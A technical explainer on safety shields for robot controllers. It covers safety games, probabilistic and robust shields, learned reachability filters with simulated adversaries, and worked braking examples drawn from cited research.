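# Carrying safety shields from simulation to physical robots and adapting them online

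## What a shield assumes about the robot

A shield is software that sits between a robot's controller and its motors. It blocks or replaces any command that, according to a model of the robot and its surroundings, could lead the robot to break a stated safety rule. The controller can be a hand-written program or a planner, but in most of the research it is a policy (a rule for choosing actions) trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward signal. A learner has to try actions without knowing their consequences, and on a physical robot some of those trials end in a collision. The risk remains after training, because nothing guarantees that a trained neural network's next command will be safe.

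Shields began in 2015 as guards for reactive systems, programs that respond continuously to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) extended them to learning agents. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), an overview in Communications of the ACM, traces their applications from computer games to, only recently, robots and self-driving cars. Most shielding techniques assume that at least part of a system model is available and that it is feasible to analyze that model formally, as *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) points out.

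### From a safety rule to a set of allowed actions

The construction has two inputs. One is the safety specification, which engineers usually write in linear temporal logic, ordinary logic with a few operators for time: G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". The main example of Alshiekh and colleagues is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and has one inflow valve. Part of its specification reads

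$$G(level > 0) \wedge G(level < 100) \wedge G\big((open \wedge X\,close) \rightarrow XX\,close \wedge XXX\,close\big)$$

In words, the tank never runs dry or overflows, and a valve that has just opened or closed stays that way for three seconds to limit wear. A rule is a safety specification if every run that violates it reaches a definite point after which nothing can repair the violation. "The robot never touches the wall" qualifies, but "The robot eventually reaches its charger" does not, because a robot that has not arrived may still arrive.

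Standard algorithms turn such a formula into a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the run step by step and enters an error state at the first violation. According to Alechina and Logan's lecture notes, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, the automaton's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, which is a good reason to keep specifications short.

The other input is the shield model. It leaves out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the tank's energy use, which the learner is trying to reduce. It gives the rest as ranges: between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 flow out. The model's one requirement, on which everything later depends, is that it must admit every sequence of events the real system can produce. It may also admit sequences that never happen.

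The automaton and the model together define a two-player safety game. Each game state pairs an automaton state with a model state. One player picks the robot's action, and the other, representing the environment, picks any outcome the model permits. The robot's side loses if the automaton ever reaches its error state. The game does not use probabilities, so unlikely outcomes count as much as likely ones.

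To solve the game, the algorithm starts with the set of all states that are not themselves violations. It then removes every state in which, for each available action, the environment has a response that leads outside the set. More states may then fail the same test because the set is smaller, so the algorithm repeats the pass until it finds no more states to remove. The remaining states form the winning region.

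Alechina and Logan give a small example with three states, 0, 1 and 2, and two actions, "stay" and "go". Only state 2 is unsafe. In state 1, the environment can move the system to state 2 after either action, so the first pass deletes state 1. In state 0, "stay" keeps the system in place, while "go" leads to state 1. The winning region is therefore state 0 alone, and "stay" is the only allowed action. The shield blocks "go" even though state 1 is not itself unsafe, because no action there can guarantee that the system avoids state 2.

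For the tank, the same procedure applied to a game of 602 states yields a shield that blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add six litres. The 93-litre limit follows from this rule and the assumed flow rates; it is not written in the specification. If the real pump delivered 3 litres per second, the limit would be wrong, and the computation would not reveal the error.

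The result can be applied before or after the controller chooses an action. A pre-shield, which Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive, gives the controller the set of allowed actions, namely those that lead into the winning region under every next outcome the model permits. A post-shield lets the controller choose freely and replaces any choice outside that set with an allowed action. Pre-shields need a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Post-shields work with a finished policy that won't be retrained, so they are the natural fit for a policy trained in simulation. During learning, however, if the learner receives the ordinary reward for an action that a post-shield has replaced, unsafe actions can become part of its best policy, and the shield can then never be removed.

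Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shields interfere as little as possible, meaning that a shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits both the model and the observations so far could turn that action into a violation. The physical robot's environment may not be one of those, so a blocked action may have been safe on that robot.

### Allowing a small risk

The game is too strict for many robots. If there is always some chance, however small, that a gust of wind or a sensor fault will cause a crash, the winning region may be empty. Probabilistic shields replace the hostile player with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model that gives the probability of each possible next state after each action.

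Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, measure each action against the safest one on offer. Their shield allows an action if its risk, multiplied by a factor δ between 0 and 1, does not exceed the lowest risk available in that state. With δ at 0.5, an action may carry up to twice the minimum risk. A more common form today uses an absolute threshold, and Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it compactly. Let $P_h(s)$ be the best achievable probability of remaining safe for $h$ steps from state $s$, and let $T(s,a,s')$ be the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. Then

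$$P_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,P_{h-1}(s') \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{allowed}(s) = \{a : P_h(s,a) \ge 1-\theta\}$$

With $h$ = 20 and θ = 0.05, an action passes if a robot that then behaves as safely as it can has at least a 95% chance of staying safe for the 20 steps. When no action passes, this definition allows any action within a small tolerance κ of the safest one. The other usual fallback is a fixed manoeuvre such as braking.

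Jansen and colleagues give two reasons for using a finite horizon. Over unlimited time the probability of some violation often reaches one, leaving nothing to compare, and the model is an approximation whose errors accumulate with every step of lookahead. But a short horizon can miss danger, as their Pac-Man experiments show. In a small maze with one ghost, a ten-step shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts the share rose only from 1% to 7%, and with four it stayed at zero, because ten steps of lookahead did not reveal in time that the ghosts could surround the player.

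The threshold does not guarantee a limit on the controller's total risk. The calculation assumes the safest possible behaviour after the current step, but the controller may behave differently. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a four-step task in which one action is harmless, the other fails 10% of the time, and the total risk may not exceed 10%. The shield allows the risky action at every step because harmless ones could always follow. A controller that takes it all four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, about 34%.

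A better shield can close this gap only by blocking some controllers that were safe. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* with a small example. The system moves to one of two states with equal probability, and each state offers a fatal action and a harmless one. The limit on total risk is 50%. A controller that takes the fatal action in only one of the two states respects the limit, while a controller that takes it in both is certain to fail. In either state, the shield has no information about what the controller would have done in the other. A shield that permits the fatal action in both states is therefore unsafe, and one that forbids it in either state overrules a controller that was within the limit. This conflict does not arise for absolute safety, where the shield from the game is both safe and as permissive as possible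 within the assumed model.

### What the proof covers

A shield guarantees that no controller, however bad, can break the specification, provided that the robot starts in the winning region, the robot and its surroundings respond only in ways the model permits, and the shield receives the true state in time to act on it. Alshiekh and colleagues prove correctness in this conditional form, showing that the specification's automaton can reach its error state only after the run has left the model. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) used a theorem prover to show that a broad class of robot controllers cannot cause collisions. They attach the same condition, "as long as the robot fits to the model", and note that formal verification cannot establish whether the model is realistic.

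Once the condition fails, the shield in the original construction stops blocking actions. The construction counts every run that leaves the model as a win for the robot's side, on the reasoning that a shield need not guarantee anything in situations its designers ruled out. An observation that contradicts the model therefore moves the game to a state from which every action wins. Alechina and Logan call this a "debatable choice", which understates the problem for a physical robot, because the shield stops protecting it at the first evidence that something is wrong.

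The experiments in the 2017 paper were unlikely to expose the problem. They used grid worlds, a simulated car, an Atari game and a simulated version of the tank, and the researchers computed the shield for the grid worlds from a precise model of the environment. The shielded agents broke no rules there, which confirms the construction but is not evidence about hardware. Hardware can break the condition in at least four ways.

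The dynamics a shield assumes can be wrong about mass, motor strength, tyre wear and, above all, grip. Komarraju, Pearson and colleagues (2026), in *Floor Friction Assessment from Robot Tire-Surface Interaction*, drove a wheeled robot back and forth over five indoor surfaces and measured how much its body's motion lagged behind its wheels. The lag was longest on soap and shortest on carpet. They note that friction is rarely known before deployment and varies with flooring material, cleaning practices and contamination, so a value that was right when measured can be wrong after the floor is washed.

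The state information a shield receives can be late or wrong. If the robot is moving at 1.0 m/s, a position reading that is a tenth of a second old is off by ten centimetres, so the shield will look up the allowed actions for a place the robot has left.

The game also advances in discrete steps, while the robot moves continuously, so the robot can clip a corner between two readings that both look safe. For this reason, Mitsch and colleagues combine differential equations for the motion with the control decisions in one model, and their safe distance depends on the length of the control cycle as well as on speed and braking power.

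Last, the robot may meet situations that the model has no state for. For example, a person may step out of a doorway, a wheel may work loose, or a camera system may mistake a glass door for open space. A shield that keeps the robot out of states labelled "collision" is of little use if the perception software attaches that label to the wrong objects.

### Two errors, and a robot that hits a wall

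A mismatch between the model and the physical robot causes two kinds of error. If the model is too optimistic, the shield allows an action that violates the safety requirement on the real robot. If it is too pessimistic, the shield rejects an action that would have been safe, an error called over-blocking. Violations are usually noticed, but over-blocking seldom is, because the robot never carries out the rejected action and its outcome is never observed. The intervention rate, which is the share of steps in which the shield changed the command, does not reveal over-blocking either, because it counts needless corrections together with those that prevented a crash.

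A simple case shows both errors. A wheeled robot drives straight at a wall at 1.0 m/s. A robot that moves at speed $v$ and brakes at a constant rate $b$ travels $v^2/(2b)$ before it stops. *Distributed motion coordination for multi-robot systems under LTL specifications* (2021) also uses this braking distance for robots whose controllers set acceleration. In the shield's model, $b$ = 2.0 m/s², so the winning region consists of all combinations of distance and speed in which the robot is at least $v^2/4$ from the wall, which is 0.25 m at 1.0 m/s. For simplicity, the shield has the robot's exact position and reacts at once. It lets the robot drive on until 0.25 m remain and then applies full braking.

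The real floor allows a deceleration of only 1.4 m/s². The robot needs 1/2.8 = 0.357 m to stop but has only 0.25 m, so it reaches the wall at about 0.55 m/s. This happens even though every part of the shield works as designed. The specification is right, the game is solved correctly, and the brakes come on at exactly the computed point.

A tenth of a second into the braking, the robot in the model is moving at 0.80 m/s with 0.160 m left, just inside the winning region. The actual robot is moving at 0.86 m/s with 0.157 m left, and by the shield's own formula it would now need 0.185 m. The mismatch is therefore detectable well before the impact, but detecting it does not help in this run. No allowed action remains, and the fallback action is full braking, which the robot is already doing as hard as the floor permits. Driving more slowly would not prevent the collision either. At every speed,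 the shield's required distance is too short by a factor of 2.0/1.4, or about 1.43, and the robot hits the wall at roughly 55% of its approach speed.

On a floor with better grip, the same shield intervenes too early. If the robot could brake at 2.8 m/s², it would need only 0.179 m to stop, but the shield would still intervene at 0.25 m. The extra seven centimetres don't matter in an open hall, but they can keep a robot from ever docking at a shelf. Adding a distance margin for a bounded set of disturbances would prevent the crash on the slippery floor, but it would make the shield intervene even earlier on the floor with better grip.

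## Building a shield from a simulator

An engineer could write the hot-water tank's model as a few ranges, but nobody can list the possible next states of a walking robot that way. A simulator can usually compute what follows from any single state, but a shield needs a claim about all states and all outcomes. Two families of methods use a simulator to build a shield. One runs the simulator from many sampled states and solves a safety game over the recorded outcomes. The other trains a neural network in simulation to estimate how close the robot will come to failure.

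### Sampling a game from simulations

In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) build shields for systems in which smooth motion alternates with sudden jumps. Their running example is a ball that a player has to keep bouncing. The state is the ball's height and velocity. Every 0.1 seconds the player either hits the ball or leaves it alone, and a hit works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. Each bounce removes a random 3 to 15% of the ball's speed. The system violates the specification if the ball is ever within a centimetre of the ground at 1 m/s or less.

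Height and velocity vary continuously, so the game would have infinitely many states. The researchers therefore cut the plane into small square cells and treat each cell as one state of the game. If $T(s,a)$ is the probability density of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$, the transitions between cells are

$$c \xrightarrow{a} c' \iff \text{there are } s \in c,\ s' \in c' \text{ with } T(s,a)(s') > 0$$

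The algorithm adds a transition from cell $c$ to cell $c'$ if any state in $c$ can reach $c'$. It then solves the game as it did for the tank, starting from the cells that lie wholly inside the specification. Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield built on these transitions is also safe for the continuous system, because every possible move of the ball appears as a move between cells. The shield also blocks some safe actions, because an action that is unsafe from one state in a cell is blocked for the whole cell.

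Computing the transitions exactly may take doubly exponential time for the ball, and the problem is undecidable once the dynamics contain trigonometric functions. The researchers therefore approximate the transitions using the simulator. They place $n$ evenly spaced points along each dimension of a cell, simulate one control period from every point under every action, and record the cells where the runs end. They either sample random effects as an extra dimension or fix them at their worst value, which for the ball is the strongest damping.

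Sampling can miss transitions. If the ball hits the ground within the period from only a small patch of a cell's states, and no sample point lies in that patch, the game omits the bounce. Removing one of the environment's moves can enlarge the winning region but never shrink it, so this kind of error can only make the shield more permissive. The safety proof relies on the game including every move, so it no longer applies, and the shield may allow an action that leads to a cell from which no strategy can keep the ball safe.

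To see how much this matters, Brorholt and colleagues drew 100 million random states of the ball and checked whether the simulator's next move was among the recorded transitions. With three points per dimension and cells no wider than 1, the move had been recorded in over 99% of cases. They then ran a random agent under the shield for a million episodes. With cells 0.02 wide and two points per dimension, the agent found an unsafe run. With four points it found none, which bounds that agent's violation rate at about five per million episodes with 99% confidence. This bound is weaker than the proof it replaces because it applies only to the random agent, while the proof covered every controller, including one that has learned to exploit transitions the sampling missed.

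Missed transitions can hide the fact that no shield exists at a given cell size, as one result for an electronic voltage converter shows. With cells 0.05 wide and two sample points per dimension, the method produced a shield that passed the random-agent test. With three or four points, the method found more transitions, which put the converter's starting state outside the winning region, so no shield existed at that cell size. The first shield had therefore depended on the missing transitions. It passed the test anyway, probably because a chain of moves between coarse cells need not match any run the converter can make. With finer cells, the method produced a shield at every sampling density tested.

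Software that computes a guaranteed superset of the reachable states avoids the problem but is much slower. For the ball, the tool JuliaReach took 41 hours to produce a shield that was safe by construction. Sampling took 19 minutes with the same cells and four points per dimension, and the two shields largely agreed.

The experiments also compared adding the shield before and after training. In a simulated cruise-control task, the average cost was 6,912 for a controller trained under the shield and 11,371 for one trained without it and shielded afterwards. Shielding a policy already trained in simulation may therefore reduce performance more than using the shield from the start of training.

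All of this took place in simulation, on systems with few variables. The largest grids had several million cells. A four-legged robot described by 36 variables would need $10^{36}$ cells, even with only ten divisions per variable.

### A value for the distance to failure

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory, replaces the list of cells with a function. It begins with a safety margin $g(x)$, which is negative exactly when state $x$ is a failure. For a car, $g$ might be the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value $V(x)$ is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it starts in $x$ and acts as well as possible while a disturbance acts as badly as possible for it. States with $V(x) \ge 0$ form the winning region. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, write the condition that $V$ satisfies as

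$$V(x) = \max_u \min_d \min\{g(x),\ V(f(x,u,d))\}$$

where $u$ is the robot's action, $d$ the disturbance and $f$ the simulator's next state. Numerical methods solve this on a grid, but only up to about six state variables.

For larger systems, reinforcement learning can estimate $V$ from simulated runs, but not by applying this equation directly. *λ-Reachability* (2026) and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both point out that the update is not a contraction, meaning it does not shrink the error each time it is applied, so repeated updates may not converge on the right answer. For example, a network that gave every state the same value, lower than any margin in the system, would satisfy the equation but contain no information.

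Fisac and colleagues found a remedy in 2019, which is to discount the future by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Without a disturbance, the discounted safety Bellman equation is

$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,g(x) + \gamma \min\{g(x),\ \max_u V(f(x,u))\}$$

This equation has a single solution, which approaches the original value as γ approaches 1. One can read γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step.

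For any γ below 1, the solution errs towards overestimating safety. If a robot's margin is 1 until it falls and −1 from then on, and it will fall in $k$ steps whatever it does, its true value is −1 but its discounted value is $1 - 2\gamma^k$. With γ = 0.99, this is positive for any fall at least 69 steps away, so the robot would count as safe even though it is certain to fall. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, calls the discounted version a good approximation but not an exact one. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) derives a different update whose only solution matches the Hamilton-Jacobi value exactly. This removes the bias in the equation, but not the error a neural network makes in fitting it.

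The shield itself is a switch between the controller's policy and a backup policy trained to maximise $V$:

$$\text{action}(x) = \begin{cases}\pi_{\text{task}}(x) & \text{if } V(x) \ge \varepsilon\\ \pi_{\text{safe}}(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This is a post-shield with a learned fallback action. The threshold ε is usually set a little above zero to allow for numerical errors and control delays. Because the rule tests the current state rather than the proposed action, ε must also cover the largest possible drop in $V$ over one control step. Sim-to-Lab-to-Real, a method for fine-tuning policies on the robot, uses a learned value this way. The exact $V$ keeps the robot in the winning region forever, but Hsu and colleagues call the learned version only a "best-effort" filter, which cannot generally prevent violations.

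### Training against a simulated adversary

A value trained on the undisturbed simulator doesn't account for model mismatch, so ISAACS brings back the disturbance $d$ as a second learning agent. It trains three networks together: a critic that estimates $V$, a safety policy that learns to raise it, and an adversary that learns to lower it by choosing disturbances within a fixed bound. The adversary learns faster than the safety policy because it moves second in the underlying game and can respond to the robot's choice. ISAACS also keeps a ranked collection of earlier adversaries and draws opponents from it so that the safety policy doesn't specialise against the latest one.

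Hsu and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car with only five state variables, so they could compute a nearly exact reference solution on a grid of 91 million values. The critic's false-safe rate was 1.4% and its false-unsafe rate was 20.4%. The trained adversary was weaker than the worst-case disturbance, so simulated play against it mislabelled as safe 12% of the states from which the safety policy would fail against that disturbance.

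The researchers then used the reference solution's adversary to attack several shields from 395 starting states. The unshielded controller failed from all of them, although the safety policy could have survived. A shield that switched when the critic's value became negative kept the car safe in 94% of runs. Raising the threshold to 0.05 brought this to 100%, but someone has to tune the threshold by hand, which is hard before the robot is in use.

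A second shield did not use the critic at run time. It simulated the proposed action followed by the safety policy, with the trained adversary interfering, and allowed the action only if the simulated car avoided failure. It was safe in 99% of runs. The last design accounted for every disturbance within the bound, not just the adversary's. For each future step, it computed a set containing every position these disturbances could push the car to, and it allowed the action only if no set touched an obstacle. Looking 50 steps ahead, this shield was safe in 100% of runs, but it intervened more often.

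Only the last of these learned shields comes with a theorem. If the check succeeds, the car stays safe for the length of the lookahead plus one step under any disturbance within the bound. The guarantee becomes permanent if every simulated path ends in a region where a known controller can keep the robot indefinitely. In the experiment, however, the researchers used a linear approximation of the car's dynamics and enlarged the disturbance bound by 5% to cover the error, without proving that 5% was enough.

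### Playing out each action on a quadruped

Computing sets of reachable states is too conservative, in the view of Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Gameplay Filters*, for an agile robot with 36 state variables. They returned to simulating one run against the trained adversary and changed the test for passing it. If $\hat{x}_1, \hat{x}_2, \dots$ are the simulated states, $F$ the set of falls and $S$ a set of stable, lowered stances, the shield allows the controller's action only if

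$$\text{for some } \tau \le H:\quad \hat{x}_\tau \in S \ \text{ and }\ \hat{x}_1,\dots,\hat{x}_\tau \notin F$$

The robot has to reach a stance it can hold, not just stay upright until the lookahead $H$ ends. In simulation, shortening the lookahead to ten steps made a shield with this requirement intervene more often but caused no falls. A shield that tested only for falls did worse at short lookaheads than no shield, because it approved actions that led to a fall just after the lookahead ended.

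Simulating the run has an advantage over querying the critic because the robot will execute exactly the fallback policy that the shield simulated, leaving only the adversary's behavior to guess. A simulated fall therefore proves that some disturbance within the bound defeats that fallback in the simulator, while a simulated success proves only that this particular adversary did not defeat it.

The hardware trials used two commercial quadrupeds, the Ghost Robotics S40 and the Unitree Go2. The researchers trained each shield in the PyBullet physics engine using the manufacturer's robot description, with flat ground and an adversary that could push anywhere on the torso with up to 50 newtons. A robot counted as fallen if any part other than a foot touched the ground. During the trials, a laptop simulated three seconds ahead about 3.5 times a second and selected the robot's policy by radio. Neither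 shield used cameras or was trained further on the physical robot.

The S40 used a hand-designed gait to walk to a goal while a person tugged it by a rope fitted with a force meter. It then crossed a slope and two foam mounds up to 15 cm high, which the training had not included. Nguyen and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

| S40 condition | Tugging: runs without a fall | Tugs withstood | Tugging: intervention rate | Terrain: runs without a fall | Terrain: intervention rate | Terrain: time to goal |
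|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated-run shield | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 17% | 10 of 10 | 19% | 41.2 s |
| Critic shield | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 10% | 5 of 10 | 22% | 33.5 s |
| No shield | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | none | 5 of 10 | none | 16.4 s |

All three falls under the simulated-run shield happened outside the modelled range, as the weakest tug that brought the robot down peaked at 52.7 newtons. Under tugging, the improvement over no shield is too large to be explained by chance. The terrain result is less certain, because ten runs without a fall are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true fall rate of up to 26%. The robot also took two and a half times as long to cross the terrain as in the successful unshielded runs. The trial does not show which interventions were necessary and which were over-blocking. Nguyen and colleagues warn against fine comparisons, because nobody can repeat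 a hand-pulled tug exactly.

On the Go2, the shielded gait stayed up in eight of ten tugging runs, while the same gait without a shield fell in all ten. The manufacturer's walking controller stayed up in seven of ten. Both the shielded gait and the manufacturer's controller stayed up in all five of their runs in which the force remained within the 50-newton bound. A difference of one run is no evidence that the shielded gait is better, so the shield mainly made a fragile gait about as robust as a commercial one.

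Training against an adversary did matter in a separate pulling test on the S40. Random sampling rarely finds the force that a robot's stance is least able to resist. A safety policy trained with random forces withstood only 43 newtons from its weakest side, while the adversarially trained policy withstood at least 100 newtons from every angle tested.

In simulation, Nguyen and colleagues trained a new adversary specifically to defeat the finished shield. The robot avoided a fall in only 3% of 1,000 games against it, compared with 84 to 89% under random forces from the modelled range. Some falls may have been unavoidable from the starting state, but the drop shows that the adversary inside the shield was far from the worst possible. The researchers advise against relying on the method alone in any system where a failure would be unacceptable.

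Later work has improved the training. *MAGICS* (2024) proves convergence to a local solution of the game, though a stronger adversary could exist outside that neighborhood. It also reports a 25-second test in which a Go2 withstood a pull that peaked above 120 newtons. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a Go2 uses a related shield to jump a 25 cm gap in both simulation and hardware. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) applies adversarially trained shields to contests between robots, where the adversary represents an opponent.

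### The simulator is still a model

Measured against the simulator, the methods err in different directions. Those that compute guaranteed supersets of the reachable states tend to block too much. Those that rely on sampled transitions, discounted values or weak adversaries tend to allow too much, and the evidence that they are safe is statistical. More computation can reduce these errors, but it only makes the shield match the simulator more closely.

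Neither method would help the robot that hit the wall if the simulator used the same braking rate as the shield's model. More simulated runs would only estimate the wrong braking distance more precisely.

An adversary can cover such a mismatch if one of its permitted disturbances has the same effect. If it can reduce the assumed braking deceleration of 2.0 m/s² by up to 0.6 m/s², an exact solution starts braking early enough for the slippery floor. Training against an adversary that can only push the robot sideways does not prepare the shield for that floor, however long the training lasts. The quadrupeds' adversary could push the torso but could not delay motor commands or corrupt joint readings, although the trained networks received exact states in simulation and estimated ones on the hardware. The S40's runs over foam suggest that resistance to pushes carries over to some unmodelled conditions,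 but no theorem identifies which.

Nguyen and colleagues defend worst-case design by comparing it to how engineers certify lifts, which is for every load up to a stated limit, not for 95% of them. They argue that whether such a design is too cautious depends on where the designer sets the limit. A lift's limit is a weight that anyone can check, but a robot's limit must also cover the difference between the simulator and the robot, which engineers can only determine by taking measurements on the robot.

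## Adding margins for disturbances and model error

The shield that let the robot hit the wall modeled only one braking rate, 2.0 m/s². A shield can guard against a slippery floor only if its model includes that possibility. Designers usually include it by giving each action a set of possible next states instead of just one.

### One action, many successors

Control engineers write the next state as

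$$x' = f(x,u,w), \qquad w \in W$$

where $x$ is the current state, $u$ the command and $w$ whatever the robot does not control. The disturbance set $W$ contains every value that $w$ may take, such as all gusts up to a certain force. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, build their shield on this equation. It allows a command only if $f(x,u,w)$ lies in the safe set for every $w$ in $W$.

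For that test to keep working, the safe set has to be one the robot can always remain in. Finding such a set means solving the same game as for the hot-water tank, with $w$ as the environment's move. For any set of states $Z$, the robust predecessor operator collects the states from which some command keeps the robot in $Z$ whatever the disturbance:

$$\mathrm{Pre}_W(Z) = \{x : \text{there is a } u \text{ such that } f(x,u,w)\in Z \text{ for every } w\in W\}$$

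If $Z_0$ is the set of states that do not themselves violate the specification, each pass of the algorithm computes

$$Z_{k+1} = Z_k \cap \mathrm{Pre}_W(Z_k)$$

The passes always reach a fixed point, the winning region, when there are finitely many states, but they may never reach one when the state space is continuous. This is one reason to use grids or the barrier functions described below.

The order of the two conditions in $\mathrm{Pre}_W$ matters because the robot must choose $u$ first, and the same $u$ has to work for every $w$. If the order were reversed, $u$ could depend on $w$, as if the robot had measured the floor's grip before deciding when to brake.

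Enlarging $W$ can shrink the winning region but never expand it. If a command keeps the robot in $Z$ under every disturbance in the larger set, it also does so under every disturbance in the smaller one, so $\mathrm{Pre}_W(Z)$ never gains a state when $W$ grows. The computations for the two disturbance sets start from the same $Z_0$, and at each pass the result for the larger $W$ stays inside the result for the smaller one. How much the region shrinks depends on the system. The game also lets $w$ change at every step, so it treats a steady side wind of unknown direction as one that may reverse ten times a second. This can make the shield more cautious than the physical uncertainty requires.

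In the robot and wall example, suppose engineers know only that full braking on the site's floors gives between 1.2 and 2.0 m/s². The worst case is the weakest braking, so the winning region consists of all states in which the distance to the wall is at least $v^2/(2\times 1.2)$. At 1.0 m/s, the shield must start braking at least 0.417 m from the wall. If the real floor gives 1.4 m/s², the robot needs only 0.357 m to stop, so it stops 0.06 m from the wall. A shield that used the true value could have started braking 0.06 m later.

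This extra distance grows with the square of the speed and reaches 0.24 m at 2.0 m/s. It also depends on the floor, and where the brakes achieve 2.0 m/s², the robot stops 0.167 m short of the wall. The protection covers only decelerations within the set. On a floor that allows only 1.1 m/s², the robot still reaches the wall, at about 0.29 m/s. The upper limit of 2.0 m/s² does not affect the margin here, but it would if a second robot were following close behind.

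### Tightening a barrier for continuous commands

For systems with too many state variables for a grid, a common alternative is a barrier function $h(x)$, which an engineer chooses so that $h(x) \ge 0$ defines the safe set. Stolz and colleagues use one for each of ten round obstacles in a simulated vehicle task:

$$h(x) = \text{distance to the obstacle} - \frac{m\,v^2}{2F_b}$$

Here $m$ is the vehicle's mass, $v$ its speed towards the obstacle and $F_b$ its maximum braking force, so the fraction is the braking distance. The shield then looks for the command closest to the controller's choice that satisfies

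$$h(f(x,u)) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x)$$

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, limits how quickly the vehicle may use up its reserve $h$. With γ = 0.2, it can lose at most a fifth of its current $h$ in one step.

A disturbance makes the next value of $h$ uncertain. If no $w$ in $W$ can lower it by more than ρ compared with the undisturbed prediction, it is enough to require

$$h(f(x,u,0)) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x) + \rho$$

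because the real value is then at least $(1-\gamma)h(x)$. For the robot and the wall, with 1.2 m/s² in the barrier and a speed near 1.0 m/s, a disturbance that shifts the next position by up to 1 cm and the next speed by up to 0.02 m/s gives a ρ of about 2.7 cm. The speed error accounts for most of it, since a faster robot needs more room to stop.

Stolz and colleagues also tighten their constraints in this way, but to cover the error from replacing the vehicle's nonlinear dynamics with a linear approximation. The approximation lets a fast solver find the command. Their simulation had no noise, so it does not show how such a margin performs against real disturbances.

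Tightening only the test can also make it impossible to pass. Suppose the robot is on the boundary, $h(x) = 0$, and the model predicts the same 1.2 m/s² of braking that the barrier assumes. Full braking keeps $h$ at zero until the robot stops, so with a margin of even a millimetre, no command passes. The design of $h$ must therefore account for the disturbance too. Stolz and colleagues state this requirement as robust control invariance, which means that from every state in the safe set, some command keeps the system in the set under all bounded disturbances. The fixed point of the game has this property by construction, but a hand-written barrier may not.

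### Probabilities that lie in intervals

Probabilistic shields need a margin too, because the transition probabilities in an MDP are estimates. An interval MDP replaces each probability with a range $[l,u]$ and represents every ordinary MDP whose probabilities lie in those ranges. Transitions missing from the model keep a probability of zero, so widening the intervals doesn't prepare a shield for an event the model lacks, such as a person stepping out of a doorway.

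Each state now has two safety values. Let $T_I$ be the set of permitted transition functions, and let both values for zero remaining steps be 1 in safe states and 0 in unsafe ones. For a safe state and $n$ steps,

$$V^{\min}_n(s) = \max_a \min_{T\in T_I} \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^{\min}_{n-1}(s')$$

$$V^{\max}_n(s) = \max_a \max_{T\in T_I} \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^{\max}_{n-1}(s')$$

The max-min and max-max values are both calculated for a robot that picks its safest action. The max-min value uses the least favourable probabilities in the intervals, and the max-max value uses the most favourable ones. A robust shield compares an action's max-min value with the safety threshold, and an optimistic shield uses the max-max value instead. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the true value lies between the two.

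The least favourable probabilities have to add up to one, so they cannot simply be read off the upper limits. Suppose an action leads to a crash with probability 10 to 30%, a skid with probability 20 to 60%, and a safe stop with probability 30 to 60%, and the robot survives half of all skids. The lower limits add up to 60%. Assigning the remaining 40 percentage points to the worst outcomes first raises the crash to its limit of 30% and the skid to 40%, and leaves the safe stop at 30%. The robot then stays safe with probability 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50%. Assigning the points to the best outcomes first gives 75%.

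Brorholt and colleagues' paper on adaptive shields shows how a robust shield and an optimistic shield can disagree. An action leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the application tolerates 20%. The robust shield assumes 30% and blocks the action, while the optimistic shield assumes 10% and allows it. If the true risk is 15%, the robust shield blocks an acceptable action, whereas if it is 25%, the optimistic shield allows too much risk. The optimistic shield is still useful during learning, because a robot that never tries an action collects no data that could narrow the interval for that action.

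Only the robust version comes with a guarantee. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute this version from a fixed set of recorded runs alone. They assume that the designer knows which states are unsafe and which transitions can occur, and they estimate only the intervals for the transition probabilities. If these intervals contain the true probabilities with 90% confidence, then every action that passes the safety threshold also meets it on the real system, with the same confidence.

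The tests used the shield with two algorithms that try to improve on the policy that collected the data, on four simulated benchmarks, with 1,000 repetitions of each experiment. The shield helped most when data was scarce. In a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs scored better on average than the average unshielded run, at every dataset size. On a simulated frozen lake with few recorded runs, the shielded policies avoided the holes but, because the intervals were wide, did not reach the goal.

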